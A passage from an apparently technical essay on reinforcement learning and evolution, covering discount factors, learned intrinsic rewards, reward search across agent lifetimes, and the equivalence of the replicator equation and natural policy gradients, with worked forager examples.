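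| Path | True value, i/(1 + 0.05i²) | Value with γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, reward 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 16 steps, reward 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 81 steps, reward 9 | 1.78 | 1.16 |

With γ = 0.975, the agent picks the right path when all the paths are open. But if only the shortest and longest paths in the table were open, it would wrongly choose the short one.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on knowing roughly how dangerous the world is. Its error was 0.814 when it assumed half the true k, which was worse than the best single discount factor, and 0.493 when it assumed twice the true k, which was only slightly better. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

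On Atari, the hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong version of DQN, on 14 of 19 games. Fedus and colleagues then built an agent that learned all ten value functions but acted only on the one with the largest γ. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, and the difference was not significant. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning several horizons at once, which gives the shared network more to predict, rather than from hyperbolic choice. This makes sense, because Atari games do not have an unknown hazard that changes from episode to episode.

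The agent that learned ten horizons but acted on one scored higher than Rainbow on 39 of the 60 games tested, lower on 18 and the same on three. Some differences were very large. It scored 64,985 on Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,792, but only 889 on Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,591. Each game had only three runs, so the results for individual games are not reliable.

### Several horizons in dopamine signals

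Brains also appear to learn over several time horizons. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice signal prediction errors with different discount factors. The neurons' discount factors were correlated across two tasks, which suggests that a neuron's discount factor is partly a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a similar spread in dopamine signals across the rat striatum, with the longest horizons in the ventral part, shorter ones in the dorsomedial part and the shortest in the dorsolateral part.

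Another experiment suggests how a circuit could encode a discount factor, γ. If the predicted value rises from 0 to V and stays there, the value terms of the prediction error add up to γV at first and −(1 − γ)V at every later step. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports this pattern in dopamine neurons when researchers stimulated the cells that feed into them. During long stimulation, the response settled below its starting level, and faster stimulation made it settle lower. Dividing the size of the positive part of the response to a single pulse by the size of the negative part gives γ.

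These findings fit the idea that hyperbolic behaviour comes from a mixture of exponential discounters, but they do not show that the mixture evolved because ancestral hazards were uncertain. The Atari experiments suggest that having several horizons may also make learning easier, even for an agent that acts on only one of them.

### Short horizons as protection against error

An agent in no danger may still do better with a low γ. Suppose there are no predators and the forager wants as much food as possible. Rich orchards have 10 units of food on half of all days, and poor ones have 10 units on one day in ten. The bush gives 2 units. The forager scouts an orchard twice and uses the average as its estimate.

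With γ = 0.99, the forager takes the path if it found fruit on either visit, so it wrongly takes the path at 19% of poor orchards and misses 25% of rich ones. With γ = 0.3, it takes the path only if it found fruit on both visits, so it is wrong about only 1% of poor orchards but misses 75% of rich ones. A mistake loses the forager 1 unit at a poor orchard and 3 at a rich one, so the lower discount factor is better if more than about 89% of orchards are poor. With ten scouting visits instead of two, that threshold rises to about 97%. With a low γ, the forager needs stronger evidence before it gives up a reward close at hand, and this caution becomes less useful as evidence accumulates.

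Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this result in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the *evaluation* discount factor γₑ, which belongs to the task and is used to measure performance, from the *guidance* discount factor γ, which the agent uses to plan. Two of the co-authors, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, also helped develop the optimal reward problem, which separates the designer's objective from the agent's reward in the same way.

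The agent in this theory estimates how its actions change the state from n observations of each action in each state, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were right. With R as the largest possible reward, S states and A actions, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The second is the cost of wrong estimates. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data, so the best γ usually lies somewhere in between and rises with n.

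Here |Π| is the number of policies that could be best in some environment with the given rewards. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy if there are no ties. As γ approaches 1, the number rises to at least A^(S−2), which for 10 states and 2 actions is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon therefore leaves the agent fewer ways to be misled by a small sample, much as a simple curve is less likely than a complicated one to fit the noise in a few data points.

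The bound is loose. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, its first term alone is 90R, while no policy can collect more than 100R. The bound predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction in 1,000 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and γₑ = 0.99. The best guidance factor averaged well below 0.99 and rose as the data increased from 5 to 50 short trajectories.

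They found the same pattern in a planner with a perfect simulator but limited time. The planner estimated the value of its options from a fixed number of simulated futures, and it scored highest at an intermediate planning depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### The penalty hidden in a lower discount factor

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower γ does inside the learning rule. A *regularizer* is a penalty that keeps a learner's estimates from following noise too closely. The prediction error with the lower discount factor can be rewritten as

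r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ].

Inside the square brackets is an ordinary prediction error with the task's own discount factor, apart from a slightly larger reward, and then one further term. That last term is what the learning rule would contain if the program paid a penalty of

((γₑ − γ)/2γ) × V(s)²

for each estimate. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore equivalent to keeping 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1, taking slightly smaller learning steps and adding a penalty of 0.05V².

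The last term in the brackets has the same form as the habituation term in Dubey and colleagues' simulations, −w₂Q(s,a), which also made agents more short-sighted. The two are identical if w₂ = (γₑ − γ)/γ and Q replaces V. This kind of habituation is therefore also a regularizer, and it may help an agent with little experience for the same reason that a short horizon does.

The program pays the penalty each time it visits a state, so it hardly restrains estimates for states it rarely sees. Amit and colleagues predicted that a lower γ would help less when the data cover the states unevenly. Experiments in small random environments supported this. A lower γ also helped more when data were scarce and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another. A standard penalty on the size of the learner's parameters brought similar gains, so an engineer could often get the same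 protection without making the agent short-sighted. (Reward centering deals with a separate problem at high γ, the large offset that all values share.)

### Learning the discount factor

If the best γ depends on how much the agent knows, a fixed value cannot be right throughout training. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust γ while the agent learns. The program first updates its parameters θ in the usual way, with a return that depends on γ:

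θ′ = θ + f(θ, γ)

It then tests the new parameters on further experience. The loss J′ in this test uses a separate discount factor, γ′, that the engineer has fixed. By the chain rule, γ affects the loss through the parameters it helped to produce, so the program changes γ by

γ ← γ − β × (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dγ),

where β is a small step size. In its simplest form, the method counts only the effect of γ on the latest update, so dθ′/dγ is ∂f/∂γ.

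Suppose the forager values the path at 3 and the orchard at 5, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its new estimate for the path is 3 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 − 3) = 3.15, which would rise by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per unit increase in γ. With γ′ = 1, a new trip along the path returns 5 on average. The estimate is lower than this, so the program raises γ. If J′ is the squared error, the average increase is 2β × (5 − 3.15) × 0.5 = 1.85β.

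Now suppose the forager was lucky and its estimate for the orchard is stuck at 10. Its estimate for the path settles at 10γ, which matches the true average of 5 only when γ = 0.5. The program therefore learns a discount factor of 0.5 even though the forager is in no danger. The learned γ measures how reliable the program's estimate of the next state is.

The test must use a fixed γ′. If it used γ itself, the program could make the path perfectly predictable by lowering γ to 0, since there is never any food along the way. In one demonstration, Xu and colleagues set γ′ to 1 and let γ vary by state in a chain. The program learned values of γ that alternated between high and low along the chain.

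The Atari program Agent57 selects its discount factor by trial. Each of its 32 policies has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight on novelty. Before each episode, a UCB-based bandit algorithm picks one of the policies, using the undiscounted game score as its reward. The bandit considers only recent episodes, so it can switch to a different discount factor as the agent improves.

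A meta-gradient method can adjust γ continuously, but it requires the program to calculate how γ influenced an update. A bandit needs only the final scores, though the agent has to play whole episodes with each option before the bandit can compare them.

### Language models without discounting

Engineers usually set γ to 1 when they train language models on problems with checkable answers. If each token counts as a step, even mild discounting has a large effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 1,000 tokens is worth about 0.00004 at the first token. With γ = 0.999, the same reward would be worth 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000, so training would favour short answers even if the designer didn't care about length.

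γ can be 1 here because every answer has a maximum length, so the total reward is finite. There is also less reason to use a short horizon than in the forager's case. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, there is no earlier reward to favor, so a lower γ would mainly weaken the signal for the early tokens.

### Descendants and learning as measures of success

Natural selection acts on time preference through its effect on descendants. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked when a gene for giving up a present benefit for a later one would neither spread nor decline. Suppose a mother sacrifices a small part of her own chance of survival to improve her daughter's chance one generation later, when the daughter is the same age. The daughter carries the gene with probability ½, so her gain must be twice her mother's loss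 for the gene to neither spread nor decline. With a stable population and 28.9 years per generation, this gives a discount rate of (ln 2)/28.9, or about 2.4% a year. The calculation does not depend on how much the mother knows or how easily she learns.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, show that Rogers's figure does not follow from his assumptions. He gives all offspring equal evolutionary value, although those who receive help have better prospects than those who do not. Mothers may also have no reason to make this kind of transfer. Robson and Szentes nonetheless credit him with the idea that utility should reflect the reproductive prospects of everyone a choice affects.

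Rogers leaves mortality out of the discount rate. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) includes it. In that paper's model, selection favours a discount rate equal to mortality plus population growth, provided that individuals' risks are independent. With 2% annual mortality and 1% annual growth, the yearly discount factor is e^(−0.03), or about 0.97. Risks that affect the whole population at once raise the rate and can make discounting non-exponential.

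Mortality is the evolutionary reason for discounting that most closely matches γ in reinforcement learning. In a task that may end at random, γᵗ is the probability that the agent will still be there to collect a reward after t steps, and the same equation gives an animal's chance of surviving to collect one. Population growth also matters to selection, because a child born later makes up a smaller share of a larger population, but it has no counterpart in γ.

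A γ that an engineer lowers to limit error, or that a program learns, only resembles this evolved impatience. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) may offer a closer evolutionary counterpart. In its model, selection makes utility steepest where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful, which Netzer argues can produce conflicts between short-run and long-run interests. If so, selection too may have shaped time preference around an agent's errors, but the model concerns the shape of utility and does not derive a discount factor from limited experience.

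Both explanations of impatience predict that young adults discount the future faster than their elders, Rogers's on evolutionary grounds and the other because an agent with little experience shortens its horizon. Children would be a better test. Rogers's model predicts that they discount delays of five to ten years only slowly, whereas an agent whose horizon grows with experience should be most impatient when it is youngest.

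## Rewards found by search across lifetimes

In most of the work described so far, people chose the form of the reward. Engineers decided to subtract an average or add a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and economists derived a moving reference point from limits they had assumed. A harder test is to have a computer score many possible rewards by how well agents do over whole lifetimes and select the best. This search automates the outer loop of the optimal reward problem. If relative rewards and fading bonuses suit limited learners in general, the search should produce them without anyone building in a preference for them.

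The reward found by the search depends on what the reward can respond to. If it can respond only to whether the agent is currently hungry, it cannot shrink as a place becomes familiar or adjust to recent meals, however long the search runs.

### A constant deduction and a dislike of thirst

Singh and colleagues' 2009 experiments used a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. Both stay in place for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps but may be in different corners in the next. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Its fitness is essentially the number of meals it eats, and drinking does not itself count.

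The agent is a Q-learner with γ = 0.99 and starting guesses close to zero. Its reward can depend only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function consists of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 combinations, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just ate | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone penalized thirst, and fitness was highest when a hungry agent received 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty. Some reward functions made agents avoid thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate less. The thirst penalty resembles the taste for eating in Samuelson and Swinkels's model because both attach reward to a means to an end. The penalty applies in all of these worlds, but the agent has to learn which corner has the water in each one.

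The negative rewards for hunger also matter. Reward functions that gave a positive number for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because such agents had no reason to explore. Negative rewards give them a reason, because subtracting a constant works like optimistic initialization. The search therefore found a reference level, but a fixed one, since a reward function made of four numbers can't represent one that changes.

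### A reward for opening empty boxes

Singh and colleagues (2010) placed two boxes in corners of the same grid. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did then could raise its fitness directly.

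The reward could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on where the agent was. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions and tested them in up to 200 sampled worlds. The best ones were:

| Agent's situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
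| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both columns, a hungry agent gets a higher reward when it opens a box than it did just before. When food arrives late, opening a box gives a reward of −0.01, which is attractive only because the agent usually gets −0.05. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between empty boxes and opening them, so they already knew how to reach and open the boxes when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for food had no such reason to visit the boxes before then.

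The reward for opening boxes also has to be the right size. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat. Singh and colleagues fixed γ at 0.99, so their search could not have found a longer horizon. A reward that arrives just before the food can partly substitute for a longer horizon, because the agent does not have to link the food to actions as far in the past.

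The constant deduction found by the search was much smaller than the reference points in earlier sections. When food was available throughout, the best reward based on food alone was 0.7 for eating and −0.005 otherwise. Apart from its scale, this is the same as 1 for each meal minus 0.007 at every step. An agent that waits beside one box can eat about once every 12 steps, because the box takes ten steps on average to close, one to open and one to empty. Its average harvest is then about 0.08 a step, more than ten times the deduction. Reward centering subtracts the full average, and Rayo and Becker's threshold is also at the expected harvest. The deduction was probably smaller here because even a small one is enough to make untried actions look better than familiar ones.

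The reward for opening boxes did not fade either. Singh and colleagues contrast it with potential-based shaping, which is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates and so loses its influence as the agent learns. When food arrives late, a shaping reward would help only if its effect lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

### Exploration that never stops

Singh and colleagues' other experiment did include a reward that depended on the past. It used the bird and the three dead-end corridors from Sorg's planning experiment, but the bird could no longer see the worm until it reached it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The search mixed a reward for eating with a bonus of

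1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, while returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best mixture | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

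The bird with the eating reward did worse than a bird that moved at random. Its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before, but the next worm was always somewhere else, so the bird got stuck. The bonus made it search the corridors one after another.

A count-based novelty bonus would be a poor substitute for the recency bonus, because it shrinks permanently while the worms keep moving. The recency bonus for an action disappears when the bird uses that action, then grows back. Evolution might therefore favour curiosity that does not fade over a lifetime if food keeps appearing in unpredictable places.

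The benefit of the bonus again depends on the agent's limits. Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for 200,000 steps and compared the original bird with one that remembered which corridors it had searched since its last meal. The bird with this memory ate 0.115 worms per step without a bonus, while the original bird ate 0.075 with the best bonus. The bonus made up for about two-thirds of the food lost through the missing memory.

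Sorg and colleagues also tested a bonus that does fade. Two squares in the middle of the grid form a dark room, where the agent cannot tell which square it is on. An agent rewarded only for eating keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes emerge on the other. The reward could also include a running measure of the model's error on each transition, designed so that ordinary chance would average out, and a bonus that shrank each time the agent repeated an action in the same state.

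The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for the fading bonus. The search therefore made the agent averse to places it could not model, whereas a reward for prediction error would have drawn it to them. With these weights, the agent avoided the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the eating reward alone and 0.0903 on the best possible route around the room.

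The search gave the fading bonus a positive weight, which is some evidence that such bonuses are useful. However, Sorg and colleagues supplied the bonus's formula, and only the sign and size of the weight came from the search. They included the bonus because every part of the agent's model is wrong at first, and an agent that avoids model error might otherwise never explore. They did not report what happened when it alone was removed.

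The weights chosen for the dark room also worked well in a second grid, where a fan blew the agent away from the food. As in the dark room, the agent's model failed to capture this effect. The dark-room weights gave 0.078 worms per step in the second grid, close to the 0.081 from weights chosen for that grid. Even the rounded weights 0.25, −1 and 0.05 did well in both.

### Following a gradient instead of testing every reward

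Testing every combination becomes impractical once a reward has more than a few adjustable numbers. A gradient method instead calculates how a small change to each number would affect the agent's fitness. The online method of Sorg and colleagues does this for agents that plan ahead. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) does the same for an agent that learns values, by tracing how each reward affects all the agent's later estimates and choices.

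In the grid with food and water, their method needed just over 100 repetitions and finished in minutes. The reward it found was almost as good as both the one from the exhaustive search and a hand-written reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise, which ignores thirst. The constant deduction may therefore account for most of the benefit for their agent, which used a different learning rule from Q-learning.

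As a shortcut, Dabney and Barto also tried using each state's value under the best policy as its reward. In a grid with a fixed goal, this did no better than random negative rewards. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, so the square next to it has a value of 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. An agent that receives these values as rewards can step back and forth between the two squares for ever, collecting 0.9 and 0.81 in turn.

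Potential-based shaping that uses these values as the potentials removes the loop. It did well when combined with the ordinary reward for the goal, and the reward that the gradient method found from a random start matched it. However, Dabney and Barto wrote the shaping reward by hand rather than finding it by search.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adapted the idea to policy-gradient agents. Their program learns a reward with parameters η, adds it to the task reward with a weight λ, and repeats two updates:

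1. It changes the policy's parameters θ to increase the total of both rewards: θ′ = θ + α × (slope of the total return).
2. It changes η to increase the task return alone: η′ = η + β × (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη).

Here α and β are step sizes and J is the expected return from the task reward. The learned reward affects J only through the policy it helps produce, as the discount factor γ does when a program learns it. To test the new policy without playing another episode, the program reuses the previous episode and corrects for the difference between the two policies.

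The forager at the fork illustrates the kind of reward this search produces. Suppose the program learns one extra reward for the path and one for the bush, both starting at zero, with α = 0.1 and λ = 1. The forager chooses each option with probability ½, so the path's score is ½. An extra reward of 1 for the path would raise the policy parameter w by 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025 on average. The return rises by about 0.625 per unit of w, so its slope with respect to the path's extra reward is 0.025 × 0.625 ≈ 0.016. The bush's score is −½, so the slope for its extra reward is −0.016.

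For any value of w, the program on average raises the path's extra reward by as much as it lowers the bush's, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The learned rewards therefore sum to zero and have the same signs as the advantages, +1.25 and −1.25, even though the program has no built-in subtraction step. They keep growing as long as the policy can improve, so they are not estimates of the advantages.

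This result depends on the learning rule as much as on the task. Adding the same amount to both rewards at the fork does not change the average policy-gradient update, so adding it gives no advantage in the outer loop. A constant did affect the Q-learner that looked for food and water, because its value estimates started near zero, and the search chose a negative constant for it. A search can therefore favour different kinds of relative reward for different learners.

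Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari games and on simulated robots, and report better performance in most cases. Their Atari results are the best from 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The scores indicate that a learned reward can help with large tasks, but they don't show what kind of reward the program learned.

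### A reward with a memory of the whole lifetime

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot fade with experience. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) removed this restriction by computing the reward with a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next. The network takes in the agent's lifetime history, including earlier episodes.

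A new agent with a random policy begins each lifetime and learns from this reward alone. The outer loop adjusts the network to increase the task reward collected over the whole lifetime:

slope for η = E[G_life × g × dθ/dη]

G_life is the task reward from the present moment to the end of the lifetime, g is the score of the action, and dθ/dη is the effect of the learned reward on the policy so far. Tracing this effect through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so the program traces it through a limited number. Another network estimates the task reward over the rest of the lifetime.

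In the first task, an invisible goal stays in one place in a set of empty rooms for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward drew agents to places they had not visited until they found the goal. It then drew them back to the goal and stopped encouraging exploration. Zheng and colleagues did not include a bonus formula, so this is the clearest case of curiosity that arises from a search and then switches off.

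The learned reward stops encouraging exploration once the agent finds the goal because it adapted to lifetimes with only one goal. In a world with many goals, it would presumably have kept the agent exploring. A count-based bonus shrinks only as the agent visits squares, so it remains large for unvisited squares even after the agent has found the goal. In the experiment, this got in the way of using the goal.

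The second task offers three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, A is worth a fixed amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per episode, while one that always chose A would average 0. An agent that knew the values of both and always chose the better one would average about 0.40. Trying A once instead of C gives up 0.25 on average, but knowing A's value then gains almost 0.15 in every later episode, which makes up the loss after two.

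The learned reward produced almost exactly this behaviour. The agent visited A and C in the first two episodes, then returned to whichever was worth more. When A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward favoured A from the third episode on. In another lifetime A might be worth 0.2 and C 0.4, so the reward for returning to A has to depend on C's value too. The reward is therefore relative, but it compares the available options with each other, rather than comparing an outcome with what the agent is used to.

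In a third task, the three objects were in boxes that the agent could open only after fetching a key. Fetching the key earned no task reward. Agents trained on the task reward never opened a box, while agents trained on the learned reward performed almost as well as possible. As with water and half-open boxes, the search attached reward to a step that leads to a benefit in every lifetime.

In the last task, A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the choice that was still worth 1. This made the agent's policy more random, and the agent adapted faster when the swap came. Habituation could also weaken an agent's preference for a good option, but it would respond to past rewards. The learned reward fell in response to the timing of the swaps, which was the same in every lifetime. If the swaps had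 come at random, the fall could not have been timed to precede them.

The learned reward did much worse when Zheng and colleagues removed its access to the agent's history. Performance also fell in every task except the empty rooms when the outer loop optimized the return from single episodes instead of whole lifetimes. Under a single-episode objective, a first visit to a bad A counts as a failure, although the agent can use what it learns there for the rest of its life. Natural selection also acts on whole lifetimes, so it could favour a taste for experiments that usually go badly.

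The researchers also compared passing on a reward with passing on a policy. Under the original conditions, a recurrent policy trained across many lifetimes did better than agents learning from the inherited reward, because it could act sensibly from the first step. But when the researchers reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down, the inherited policy did badly. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent ended up. It also helped agents that could move diagonally and agents that used Q-learning. This suggests that selection may act on tastes as well as reflexes partly because a taste can remain useful when the body changes.

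### Wider searches

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and the possible rewards with a particular result in mind. Singh and colleagues set how quickly the boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile, and Sorg and colleagues picked reward terms they expected to compensate for each agent's weakness. The searches confirm that such rewards can help, but they are weak evidence that selection would find them among all the rewards a brain could produce.

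One response is to include information that the reward does not need. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same grid with food and water but searched with genetic programming, which keeps the best of a population of small programs and varies them over many generations. Given only hunger and thirst, it found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, partly because it could use any number instead of choosing from a fixed list. Adding the agent's position slowed progress for about ten generations but then produced a slightly better reward. Adding two or four random numbers as distractions slowed progress relatively little. This suggests that the search can pick out the useful information, at least in a small grid. The results are preliminary, and memory of past rewards played no role in the task.

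An outer loop can also work without an explicit score. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman simulated a population in which survival and reproduction were the only feedback. Each individual inherited one network for choosing actions and another for evaluating situations, and learned during its life. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than populations with only one. However, Singh and colleagues point out that the evolved evaluation network was closer to a ready-made value function than to a primary reward such as the taste of food. The experiment therefore supports combining inherited evaluation with learning, but it doesn't show which features a primary reward would acquire.

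Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched over programs that can contain neural networks. They hypothesized that evolution produced curiosity to make animals explore early in life. One part of each program calculates a curiosity reward from the agent's experience. Another part combines it with the task reward, and the combination can depend on how much of the agent's lifetime has passed. PPO then trains the agent on the combined reward, and the outer loop scores each program by the agent's total task reward.

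Even with at most seven components per program, there were tens of thousands of candidates, and testing all of them on hard tasks would have taken decades of computing time. Alet and colleagues discarded duplicates, tried programs on easy tasks first, and stopped runs that fell behind. They also predicted each program's performance from its components. The predictions correlated with the actual results at only 0.54, but this was enough to find most of the best programs after searching half of the space.

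The search found two curiosity algorithms that Alet and colleagues believe were new. They matched or outperformed published ones on tasks ranging from grid navigation to landing a spacecraft and controlling simulated walking robots. This range is much wider than in the other searches, which makes the success harder to attribute to a task built to favour one reward.

But the search was less open-ended in another way. Its components could be combined into random network distillation, whose bonus fades as a network trains, and the combining program could use the lifetime clock to phase curiosity out directly. Alet and colleagues also fixed the learning algorithm, so their search could not replace PPO's advantage calculation. A fading bonus from such a search would show that fading is useful across many tasks, but it would be weaker evidence of independent discovery than the reward in the empty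 rooms, where the only building block was a general-purpose network with a memory.

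## The equation that selection and policy gradients share

Most searches over reward functions use a computer to score the candidates. Natural selection has no separate scoring step, and types that leave more offspring simply become more common. The *replicator equation*, the standard model of this process in evolutionary game theory, subtracts the population's average fitness from each type's fitness, much as a policy-gradient program subtracts an average reward. For one form of policy-gradient training, the update equation is identical to the replicator equation.

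### Shares and probabilities

Suppose that individuals of type i leave offspring at a rate f_i, their fitness, and that offspring resemble their parents. The number of individuals of type i then grows at the rate f_i. The type's share of the population, w_i, grows more slowly because the other types are multiplying too:

dw_i/dt = w_i (f_i − f̄), where f̄ = Σ w_j f_j is the population's mean fitness.

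Mean fitness appears in the equation only because the shares must add up to 1. A type with below-average fitness loses share even if its numbers grow, and adding 10 to every type's fitness leaves the changes in share the same.

Now consider an agent that keeps a preference number y_i for each action and chooses action i with probability

π_i = e^(y_i) / Σ e^(y_j).

This formula is called the *softmax*. With two actions it reduces to the forager's formula at the fork. When the preferences change, the probabilities change by

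dπ_i/dt = π_i (dy_i/dt − Σ π_j dy_j/dt).

If each action's preference rises at a rate equal to its average reward r_i, the action's probability π_i changes at the rate π_i (r_i − r̄). This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness.

The ordinary policy gradient instead changes each preference y_i in proportion to π_i (r_i − r̄), the slope of the expected reward with respect to y_i. The learner therefore changes its preference for a rare action slowly, however good the action is. The table compares the two rules for three types of actions.

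| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share or probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fitness or average reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference from the mean, 1.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Rate of change, replicator equation | −0.35 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Rate of change, ordinary gradient | −0.127 | +0.056 | +0.071 |

The rule that matches the replicator equation is the *natural gradient*. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) explains that the ordinary gradient finds the steepest improvement for a given change in the parameters, so it depends on how the engineer parameterized the policy. The natural gradient instead measures a change by how much the probabilities shift. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that, for a softmax, this correction cancels the extra factor π_i and leaves dy_i/dt = r_i.

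Selection and the natural gradient therefore have a shared equation, the strongest of the three grades. Population shares correspond to action probabilities, fitness to average reward, mean fitness to the value of the state, and the difference f_i − f̄ to the advantage.

An agent can also follow this equation, on average, without calculating a gradient. Suppose it receives a payoff u between 0 and 1 and moves the probability of the action it just took a fraction κu of the way towards 1, shrinking the other probabilities in proportion. Averaged over the agent's choices, the probability of action i changes by

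κ π_i (u_i − ū).

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proves that a version of a learning theory Bush and Mosteller published in the 1950s converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. In this version, every payoff strengthens the action that earned it, but actions with below-average payoffs still become rarer because the others gain more. According to an abstract of the working paper, the result holds only under conditions that Börgers and Sarin specify.

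### Rare good actions

The extra factor in the ordinary gradient matters most when a good action is rare. If two actions differ in average reward by 1 and the better one starts with a probability of 0.01, its probability reaches 0.5 after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under the ordinary gradient. If it starts at 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 506. Larger learning steps would shorten both ordinary-gradient times, but an action that starts out ten times rarer would still take more than nine times as long.

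The two rules also differ when two actions have equal rewards. If the second and third actions in the table both had a reward of 2, the replicator equation would keep their probabilities in the ratio 3:2. The ordinary gradient would raise the preference for the more probable action faster, so the ratio would grow.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show how slow growth can hurt an agent when its circumstances change. Their learner tries to match an opponent's coin, which shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner can also forfeit a round, which is never worthwhile. They measured *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds with the ordinary policy gradient, but stayed constant with a rule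 equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

Their remedy for neural networks is to change one line of the program so that it skips the gradient of the softmax. This applies the natural gradient only to the final step from preferences to probabilities, and the ordinary gradient to the rest of the network. They tested it on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding game, and reversed the sign of the rewards partway through training. In all three games, the modified program approached equilibrium faster and ended closer to it than the ordinary policy gradient did.

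The modified update responds faster, but Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that it is noisier when the agent must learn from sampled actions. An action with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 tries, so the agent has to multiply its effect by 1,000 to get the right average. In the ordinary gradient, the extra factor π cancels this multiplication. Noise is less of a problem in a large population, because a type with a share of 0.001 still has 1,000 members among a million animals, and selection acts on all of them in every generation.

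### Evolution strategies

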